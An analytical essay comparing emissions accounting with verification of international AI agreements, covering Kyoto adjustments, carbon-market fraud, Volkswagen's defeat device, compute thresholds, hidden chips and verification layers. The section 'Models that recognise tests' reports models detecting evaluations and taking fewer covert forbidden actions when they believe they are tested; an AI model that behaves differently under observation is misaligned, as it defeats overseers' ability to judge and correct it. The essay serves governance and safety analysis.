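Experts disagree about how much there is to gain from hiding an AI project. At one extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain enough of a lead to dominate the world. At the other, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt it. Toby Ord's conclusion about leaks also suggests a smaller gain.

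If Bostrom is right, it is hard to think of a penalty larger than the gain that one nuclear power could credibly threaten against another. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a secret project might win a few months' lead at the risk of wrecking an agreement, which does not seem worth it. Present evidence cannot settle which view is right, but deterrence depends on what a government believes it would gain, so an agreement has to restrain governments that agree with Bostrom even if he is wrong.

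A carbon regulator can fine a power company years after the offence, but a state whose AI project had given it a decisive lead could refuse to pay. Deterrence would then depend on the chance of detecting the deception before the project succeeds.

### What Kyoto could punish

The Paris rules allow reviewers to do little more than give advice. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits for developed countries, went further. If a country left out a source or departed from the IPCC's methods, and did not fix the problem, reviewers could replace its figure with their own. They called this an adjustment. UNFCCC guidance on adjustments told them to make a simple estimate, preferably with the IPCC's default method, and then apply a "conservativeness factor":

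adjusted estimate = simple estimate × conservativeness factor

This factor raised the emissions estimate for any year in which the limit applied. If a country gave no figure for its landfills and reviewers estimated 10 million tonnes, a hypothetical factor of 1.2 would raise the estimate to 12 million. The rules instead lowered the estimate for the base year, which determined the size of the limit. An adjustment could never leave a country better off than its own figure would have.

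The rule is useful because reviewers don't have to find out whether an omission was careless or deliberate. In either case, the country can expect to do worse than if it had reported properly.

But the rule dealt with missing figures and bad methods, and was much weaker against invented data. The guidance told review teams not to carry out "time-consuming searches" for national data that the country had not given them. If they used international databases instead, it favoured those whose data originally came from the countries themselves. A government that invented a consistent set of statistics and then followed the correct method would probably have faced little risk of an adjustment.

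Kyoto also had a compliance committee, with one branch to give advice and another to enforce the rules. The UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* sets out the penalty for emitting too much. After the final review, a country had 100 days to buy enough allowances to cover its excess. If it still fell short, the enforcement branch would suspend its right to sell allowances and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its limit for the next period.

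The penalty only affected countries that stayed in the treaty. Canada was far above its limit and left in December 2012, before the branch could impose the penalty. C2ES (2000) had already observed that compliance with such agreements is "more often a matter of will than compulsion".

Greece was the subject of an early enforcement case. In 2007 it moved the technical work on its inventory from a contractor to its environment ministry, and it submitted the inventory due that April in November. By early 2008 it had given part of the work to another contractor. The review team could not meet the new staff to judge their competence and doubted that the system would keep working through the changes. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), the enforcement branch declared Greece in non-compliance in April 2008, by eight votes to one, and barred it from Kyoto's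 trading schemes.

Another review team then visited and found that the new system worked. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) restored Greece's trading rights in November.

Neither decision accuses Greece of falsifying anything. The branch punished weak administration, which was reasonable because nobody should trust allowances from a country that can't maintain an inventory. The case gives little idea of how the branch would have dealt with a competent government that falsified its inventory.

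Reviewers in the Paris system have fewer powers and many more countries to review. Gillenwater (2019), in *What reforms does the UNFCCC Expert Review Process need*, estimated that the system would need about three times as many experts as were then available. Reviewers would therefore have little time to look for fraud, even if the rules required it.

### False coal data in China

Governments have encountered much more deliberate falsification in carbon markets, where reporting lower emissions saves a company money. China launched its national market in July 2021, initially only for the power sector, which produces about 40 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* reports that the environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams that autumn to test coal and compare companies' reports with the underlying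 records.

In March 2022 the ministry named four consultancies and accused them of failings that ranged from incompetence to fraud (S&P Global, 2022). It said that one firm had forged test reports and advised clients to submit fake coal samples, and that the firm's contract promised to turn a client's losses on allowances into profits. It also said that the people who signed the reports at another firm, SinoCarbon, had not done the checking, and that staff from a third mostly walked around the site and took pictures. SinoCarbon blamed quarantine rules for its poor work and said that companies had deceived it with falsified documents.

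The scandal therefore involved fraud, laziness and possibly an honest verifier that had been fooled. All three can produce a signed report with a wrong number in it, and the ministry had to check the coal and the original records to tell them apart.

One of the ministry's rules had made things worse. A company that failed to submit monthly coal samples had to assume that its coal contained 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, about 30 per cent more than the IPCC's default for ordinary hard coal. For the plant that burns a million tonnes a year, this would add about 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its reported emissions, which would require about 40 million yuan of allowances at the average price. In a second article, S&P Global (2022) links the falsification to this high value, which the ministry lowered that June.

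The rule used the same logic as Kyoto's conservativeness factor. A harsh default encourages companies to measure their coal, but it also gives a company that failed to keep its samples a strong reason to invent some. Something similar could happen if an AI agreement treated all unexplained chip-hours as prohibited training. Operators would keep better records, but some operators with gaps in their records would be tempted to make up the missing entries.

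China's early penalties were also too small to deter much. Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* puts the old maximum fine for non-compliance at 30,000 yuan, about the price of 530 tonnes of allowances. A plant that hid 244,000 tonnes would have saved far more than that. Under regulations that took effect in May 2024, the fine for false reporting is five to ten times the illegal income. A fine of five times the gain should deter a company if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent, and a fine of ten times the gain should do so if the chance is above 10 per cent. A company in Ningxia has since been fined 424 million yuan under the new rules for failing to hand over allowances. It was not accused of false reporting, but the case suggests that the authorities will use their new powers.

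They have also changed how reports are checked. Power companies and others in the market now submit data every month, and provincial governments choose and pay for a set of verifiers, which gives those verifiers less reason to please the companies they check. A development-agency representative told Dünnenberger and colleagues that fraud had become markedly harder, and that most remaining errors are unintentional because many operators still don't know how to calculate or report the data. This is one interview, but an official in Alberta also told them that most non-compliance involves simple mistakes. The mistakes there go both for and against the company, as one would expect of honest mistakes. Alberta usually asks the company to correct and resubmit its figures, and generally keeps its harsher measures for companies that meant to mislead.

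### A car that recognised its test

The best-known case of cheating on emissions involved nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rather than greenhouse gases. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only during the test, and in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

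The laboratory instruments correctly measured the car's exhaust emissions, but the car was behaving differently from the way it did on the road. Repeating the test would have produced more low readings, and their average would have been just as misleading.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, about five years after the first of the cars went on sale in the United States. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, and admitted the deception only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. criminal and civil penalties. If anyone at the company had weighed a penalty that large against the gain, they presumably thought detection very unlikely.

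### A difference of kind or of degree?

Emissions accounting also has to deal with dishonest reporters. Reviewers of national inventories can usually assume good faith because a government has little to gain by lying to them. Once a tonne of emissions has a price, some companies lie, and regulators respond by requiring original records and second checks and by imposing large fines. AI verification would need all of these. To that extent, it differs from emissions accounting only in degree, depending on how much the reporter stands to gain.

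Many errors in AI reports would be innocent too. A developer might leave out the compute used to train a teacher model because the rule was vague, or miscalculate how much of its chips' capacity it had used. The right response is to ask for a correction, as Alberta does. A regime that treated every such error as cheating would soon lose developers' cooperation.

The comparison is much weaker between rival states when one may have an undeclared site. China's ministry could send 31 teams to Chinese power companies and punish the firms they caught, but no ministry can do that in another country. Emissions accounting has the same weakness between states, but it matters less there because the gain from lying is small and the gases still leave a trace in the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace and could be worth far more to the state that hid it. The difference seems close to one of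 kind, though better ways of finding undeclared clusters would narrow it.

### Models that recognise tests

Once an AI model crosses a compute threshold, somebody has to test what it can do. The model may learn to distinguish a test from real use without anyone at the developer intending it, which is a problem peculiar to AI. A gas doesn't change its behaviour when a scientist samples it, and Volkswagen's cars changed theirs in emissions tests only because engineers wrote software to do it.

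The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell test material from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that year that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they thought they were being tested.

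This means a developer can report its test results honestly and still mislead the regulator. The threat of a fine might make the company test more carefully, but it can't deter a deception that nobody at the company chose. Running more tests may not help much either. If a model hides a skill whenever it recognises a test, ten such tests will all be wrong in the same direction, like the ten figures in the falsified inventory. Testers would need a trial that the model can't distinguish from normal use, the equivalent of West Virginia's drive on ordinary roads. Such trials get harder to design as models get better at noticing the difference. The count of operations used in training doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model does in a test.

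## How large an error and how long a delay can each system tolerate?

Even an honest count of chips or operations will be somewhat wrong and late. Emissions accounting still works with errors of several per cent and delays of several years. Whether AI verification could do the same depends on how much harm the uncounted chips or operations could cause, and how soon.

### A missing 5 per cent

Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and its inventory misses 5 per cent of that. At the IPCC's best estimate, the missing 25 million tonnes cause roughly 0.00001 °C of warming. If nobody notices the error for thirty years, the unreported emissions will have caused about 0.0003 °C. A smaller error would leave proportionally less warming unreported.

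Now suppose a country has a million chips of the H100 class and its declaration misses 5 per cent of them. Each of the 50,000 missing chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second at most. At 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), they perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,780,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough for a training run above the 10^26-operation threshold in the California and New York laws. The calculation assumes that all the missing chips work on one job, that their links are fast enough to keep them 40 per cent busy, and that their owner can supply about 70 megawatts of power. If the 50,000 missing chips are clerical errors spread across hundreds of companies' data centres, no such run is possible. A government that hid them would presumably keep them where it could use them together.

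The run would not necessarily be dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and no catastrophe followed. The danger also depends on what the other 950,000 chips are allowed to do. If companies can train on them freely, a secret project with a twentieth of the compute will probably lag behind. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, it would be about 0.5 points behind, half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But if an agreement has stopped everyone else from doing large runs, the secret project could be the largest in the world, so a stricter agreement can tolerate less error.

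The table gives the number of hidden chips needed for runs of three sizes, at the same working rate, and their share of the million.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 (3.2%) | 7,900 (0.8%) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 (0.3%) | 790 (0.08%) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 (0.03%) | 79 (0.008%) |

For the imaginary fleet, the Paris allowance of 0.1 per cent for skipped sources would be 1,000 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than the European Union's threshold. If the fleet grew to ten million, the same 0.1 per cent would be 10,000 chips. A percentage works for errors in emissions because an inventory that misses a given percentage of emissions also misses roughly that percentage of the warming, but an AI verifier needs to know the number of missing chips.

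### How late the Paris figures are

UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) allows data to be two years old, so the first reports only had to run to 2022. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in January 2023 might not appear until the second report, due at the end of 2026, almost four years later. For a developing country that claims an extra year, the longest wait is almost five years. The wait is shorter for developed countries because they must also submit an inventory in the years between reports. Some countries file early. Azerbaijan submitted its second report in November 2026, with an inventory that ran to 2024, according to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency.

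The review then takes seven or eight months if everyone meets the deadlines. Preparation takes at least 14 weeks before the review week, and finishing the report takes up to four months after it. A developing country may take two more months to comment.

Many reports have to wait for review, since the secretariat may spread the reviews over the two years between reports. Surkes's *UN climate delegation in Israel to examine progress on cutting global warming emissions* describes a review team arriving in Jerusalem after COP31, the UN climate summit of November 2026. Israel had submitted its report about a year and a half earlier, in April 2025, and its next one was due within weeks.

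Six weeks before the second round was due, about a fifth of the first reports were still waiting for a review. A draft summit decision of 19 November, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), gives 140 first reports and 112 reviews. Governments could not agree on the final text, as Stiell (2026) acknowledges in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, but that is no reason to doubt the draft's figures. A UNFCCC list (2026) shows 82 review weeks held by mid-May 2026. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026) counts 50 reviews completed by the end of 2025, which matches the number of review weeks on the list by then, so "completed" seems to mean that the week has taken place, with the published report to follow.

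Lack of money may cause further delays, since UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) makes the plans for the rest of 2026 and 2027 conditional on extra funds. Faults also take time to correct. PATPA's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides, warns governments that they may lack the data or resources to act on some recommendations before their next report. The Paris compliance committee can look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies", but in May 2026 the lead reviewers were still helping it define that phrase. Because reports come only every two years, a fault would presumably have to last at least that long to count as persistent.

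The global data are older still. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) describes the UN's October 2026 summary of the first reports, which covers progress from 2020 to 2022.

All this is slow, but the delay is mostly tolerable for the climate. If it takes three years to discover the missing 25 million tonnes a year, the country has hidden 75 million tonnes, enough to cause about 0.00003 °C of warming. A late correction is still useful. Compilers have to recalculate earlier years when they change a method, so the whole record improves, and the government can make deeper cuts to compensate. Delay can do lasting harm, since a government with outdated figures may approve a coal plant that then runs for forty years. But the harm grows slowly enough that people can notice the mistake and still prevent or offset most of the damage.

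### Two years of AI development

At the rate assumed above, the 50,000 hidden chips pass 10^26 FLOP after 58 days. They could complete twelve such runs in the two years between reports. A government that discovered a run afterwards could still demand the chips or try to restrict the model's use, but it could not undo the training or be sure it had found every copy of the model.

AI capabilities also change quickly over such a period. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure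 lengths beyond 16 hours.

The doubling time for this length depends on the period and the measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
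|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 8.2 | about 290 times |
| 4 months | UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, rounded | 6 | 64 times |
| 196 days | METR, full series since 2019 | 3.7 | about 13 times |

If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a report with a two-year lag might describe systems that handle one-hour tasks when the newest can handle 64-hour tasks. A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 64-fold increase in risk, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where progress has been especially fast. The trend may not last, and Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a two-year-old report would describe systems very different from the newest ones.

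A tolerance set as a fixed number of chips also goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then two years from now 50,000 chips will be able to do what 1.8 million can do today.

### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. Its Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses this "conversion time" to help decide how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion.

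| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detect within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | days to weeks | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | days to weeks | one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | one to three months | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | three to twelve months | one year |

These amounts don't grow with the size of a country's nuclear industry, so a small percentage error at a large plant can exceed them. If a plant separates 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be out by 70 kilograms, almost nine significant quantities. The same problem arises with the 50,000 chips. At nuclear plants, the IAEA adds seals, cameras and frequent inspections so that it doesn't have to rely on the material balance alone.

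The goals are partly compromises. The agency thinks a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so detecting a diversion after a month may be too late. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that skilled designers needed much less material and that the significant quantities should be cut to about an eighth. But even a disputed goal lets inspectors work out how often to visit a plant and how accurately to measure its contents. The Paris rules set no similar goals and hardly need them, because no specific amount of unreported emissions is equivalent to a bomb's worth of plutonium.

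### What would a significant quantity of compute be?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and looks for AI equivalents. The AI equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, including its chips, servers, memory, network and cooling. Krawec considers this sound in principle but unlikely soon, because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. She also describes a voluntary scheme in which countries give the IAEA extra information, such as trade data, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. She argues that verification works well only when there are formal benchmarks to check against, and that AI has none yet.

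MIRI has made the closest proposal to a significant quantity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and three colleagues draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. At the rate used above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, though a cheater could do it in 90 days by linking twenty such clusters. The monitoring threshold therefore leaves a wide margin, which seems wise if algorithms keep improving, but 16 chips are 0.0016 per cent of a fleet of a million. No national emissions inventory is nearly that precise, and a verifier would have to track individual chips to achieve such precision.

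A detection time is harder to choose. Someone who diverts plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, whereas a data centre that serves customers by day may be able to start training the same evening. Most of the warning time therefore comes from the length of the training run. In 30 days the 50,000 hidden chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what they need to reach 10^26. An inspectorate that detected missing chips within a month, as the IAEA aims to do for separated plutonium, would have time to intervene. But monthly counts would not help if each had the same 5 per cent error, because they would miss the same 50,000 chips every time.

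More frequent checks help more when inspectors examine what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips keep occasional records of the model they are training, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips for signs of a prohibited run. Inspectors are more likely to find a bigger run because it uses more chips or lasts longer. They can therefore base the sample on the size of run they want to catch, much as nuclear inspectors base theirs on a significant quantity. Sampling would still miss chips that nobody had declared.

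### Deadlines in AI law

Lawmakers have already chosen much shorter deadlines for AI than the Paris rules set for emissions.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or will meet it | Two weeks after the developer knows |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
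| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The European deadline can fall while training is still going on. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips passes 10^25 FLOP after about ten days, so the developer of a 100-day run should notify the European Commission by day 24 at the latest. The notice should usually come earlier, because a developer has to plan such a run and will know in advance that it will cross the threshold. California instead requires a public report when a company releases a new model, which may be months after training ends. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

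In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they planned to start within the next six months. This would have given the earliest warning of any of these systems, but President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

These deadlines suit the speed of AI much better than a two-year reporting cycle would. But each depends on the developer to report what it knows, so a developer that is hiding a training run won't send a notice. The incident deadlines also start only when the developer learns or decides that something has gone wrong, so one that doesn't notice an incident for six months can report it six months late and still comply.

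## What can AI verification keep from emissions accounting, and what must it add?

If a developer sends no notice, its own government can still demand purchase records and electricity bills, question staff under oath and fine the company for lying. Nobody can do this to another government. So the emissions model works fairly well for a state regulating its own AI companies, but two rival states would have to add a good deal to it to check on each other.

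### Inside one jurisdiction

A regulator who wanted to copy the carbon markets would start with rules for counting, and the European Union already has some. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 let a developer estimate training compute in either of two ways, which for an ordinary language model come to:

from the hardware: chips × time × peak speed × share of the peak speed achieved

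from the model: 6 × parameters × fragments of training text

For the earlier run of 30,000 H100 chips over 100 days, the first method gives about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second gives 9 × 10^25, about 13 per cent less. Long runs crash and restart, so a gap of that size would not be surprising, but a gap of 40 per cent would make an auditor ask what else the chips were doing. Comparing the two figures is much like the reference approach for fuel, except that here both come from the company's own records.

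The developer must judge, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

The guidelines also define when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. Roughly, it does so when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Emissions accounting has many boundary rules like this, such as those for ships' fuel. But this one shares the problems of counting operations. If Epoch AI's guess is right, OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute, so an outside firm that did the same would have stayed well below a third.

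Standard forms are easy to copy too. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes one, with fields for training compute and energy use. AI rules could also borrow the codes that countries use in their Paris Agreement inventories to explain why a box is empty. Such codes would help in New York City, which since 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit could mean either that an employer had broken the law or that the law didn't apply. If every employer had to file at least the equivalent of "NO" ("not occurring"), the city would know which ones to question.

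Requiring audits of the most advanced models has been harder. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made their developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. An annual audit requirement would need accredited verifiers like those in Quebec's carbon market, but few people could do this work for AI, and there is no settled test of who is competent.

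Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and that companies must complete some security assessments before launch. These duties apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, which may not include a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Zhao compares China's system with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to put an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with an employee's access during training. Neither Chinese rules nor American law gives outside evaluators such a continuing role. An embedded evaluator would resemble a bank examiner more than an emissions reviewer, who sees the report long after the emissions occurred.

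Domestic regulators can also protect secrets and punish lies more easily. The European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and must keep what it learns confidential. It can fine a developer that supplies false information up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million. That could outweigh what most companies would gain from a false report, if someone has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

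Domestic law can get stricter as regulators learn. China tightened its carbon market rules this way, and the European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. A poor first version is therefore tolerable, since whoever wrote it can fix it.

Governments rarely apply such rules to themselves. The European AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In a domestic regime, this exemption is a modest gap, like the omission of military fuel from an emissions inventory, but a rival government would be most interested in the exempt systems.

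### Four questions for a verifier

Verification can make an agreement safer for two rivals who already have a reason to sign it, but it can't create that reason. Daley's test case in War on the Rocks, in which the United States and China must both declare large training runs, depends on both wanting fewer surprises from each other and on neither expecting a small temporary lead to bring a lasting monopoly. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have the same two countries lead a coalition, and it makes verification central because the two don't trust each other.

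The most detailed design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not gone through formal peer review. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Organisations that own or use that many chips would have to declare both the chips and the work, in confidence. A verifier would then have to answer four questions:

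1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Is all the large-scale work at the known data centres accounted for?
4. Does anyone have an undeclared data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Reviewers of an emissions report spend most of their time on a version of the second question.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier's checks are weakest. If the checks would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of undeclared sites, the government will use an undeclared site and face a 30 per cent chance of detection. A single weakness matters less in an emissions inventory, because one bad estimate usually has only a limited effect on the total.

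Knowing what work the chips did is also not enough. Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier could prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark on a test, without anyone knowing whether the rule makes the world safer. They reasonably leave that problem to others, but until it is solved, even a perfect verification system could enforce the wrong limit.

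### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to collect evidence, which they call layers. The aim is to answer all four questions with each layer alone, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it would do | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Solutions to open technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
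| Network taps | Read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measure things such as power use, to see whether the declared work adds up | Making and fitting the sensors, and probably a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately, and reward them | Little preparation; success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
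| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | Possibly no agreement at all, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

In emissions accounting, the closest equivalent to the first three is a monitor in a chimney, which is rarely worth its cost for carbon dioxide alone. An AI verifier has nothing like the fuel figures to use instead, so it has a much better reason to pay for instruments.

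If a chip costs $30,000, replacing a fleet of a million would cost $30 billion. Taps and sensors could go onto existing chips, which is a large part of their appeal. On-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but a government would have to trust circuits that a supplier in another country may have designed.

The verification layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready, and they have worked for emissions. Investigators and reporters, not air samples, identified the industry behind the illegal CFC-11. A large training run also involves many people who could report a violation, though a secret state project would choose its staff carefully.

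Several weak layers can make a fairly strong system. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would catch it would be:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent. This may be optimistic for a secret government project, where a single authority controls the building, the equipment and the staff. If all three layers always failed together, the chance would be back at 50 per cent.

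They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they think a determined state could probably still get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until much more research is done. They want governments and companies to pay for that research, run pilot schemes and have experts attack the designs before anyone relies on them.

A working system could also leak secrets, hold back useful work, or concentrate power in whoever runs it, dangers that emissions reviewers have never had to consider. Some of the proposed hardware could block a forbidden computation as well as detect it, whereas reviewers under the Paris Agreement cannot shut down a power station. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve before the hardware blocks anything.

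AI verification can keep the Paris system's practice of starting with a question. If the evidence were ambiguous, the verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular point, and then demand closer access for a narrow purpose. It could then ask for a temporary halt at a cluster or impose a partial penalty. Most innocent errors would presumably be resolved at the first step. If the evidence showed a serious breach, the other parties could respond with sanctions or export controls, or stop complying themselves. These responses work best as threats because they all hurt the country that uses them.

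### Sealed records

Any answer to the first and third questions depends mainly on an operator's register of what its chips did, which is also the document the operator least wants a rival to read. Cryptography lets the operator commit to the register now and reveal small parts of it later.

The method relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. If a single digit in the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

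During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and code used to produce it from the previous copy. The developer keeps these files and sends the verifier only their fingerprints. Later, the verifier picks random stretches of the run to check. The developer loads the files for those stretches onto a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together. The cluster checks that the files match the fingerprints sent earlier, repeats the training for each stretch, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two should agree, apart from small rounding differences. The verifier learns whether they do, but the files stay inside the cluster.

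Suppose the developer of a 100-day run saves a copy every hour, which makes 2,400 stretches, and that 5 per cent of the records are false. If the verifier checks 60 of them, its chance of picking at least one false record is about:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

Repeating 60 hours of a 100-day run takes 2.5 per cent of the original compute. If the run used 30,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 750 similar chips could repeat those hours in 100 days. If the developer saved a copy of the model every minute instead of every hour, checking 60 one-minute stretches would take only 0.04 per cent of the compute, but the developer would have to keep 144,000 copies. A model with 0.9 trillion parameters takes up about 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the copies would fill roughly 260,000 terabytes, compared with 4,300 for hourly copies. An agreement would have to balance the storage needed for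 copies against the compute needed for checking.

Checking a sample of stretches from a training run is a big improvement on choosing 10 data centres to visit out of 100. The chance of finding a false stretch depends on how many stretches are checked and what share of them are false, and hardly at all on the length of the run. But sampling misses the same things here as it does in site visits, so designers combine it with sensors or a count of chip-hours.

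As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without showing the data. That would let the United States and China check compliance with a treaty without sharing their secrets. There is interest on the Chinese side as well. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong also points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but proving an entire large training run this way would take far more computation than the run itself, so re-running samples looks more practical for now.

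A related technique called Confidential Computing, which some chips already offer, could help with tests of finished models. The developer supplies its model and the verifier supplies its test questions, both encrypted. Both sides have already read the program that will run the test. The chip decrypts the material only inside a protected area, runs only that program, and signs the result. The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't prepare for them, and the verifier doesn't see the weights. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy. They add that there is reason to think skilled attackers could break the current versions. That risk is acceptable in a pilot between a friendly government and a willing company, but much less so between rival states.

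### Access in place of technology

Governments that wanted an agreement soon could make up for some of the missing technology by letting inspectors in. This is the most useful practical point in Scher and Thiergart's work, which MIRI's *Summary* retold in 2026. It sorts verification into three goals: knowing where the AI chips are, that they aren't doing large-scale training, and that tests of a model are genuine.

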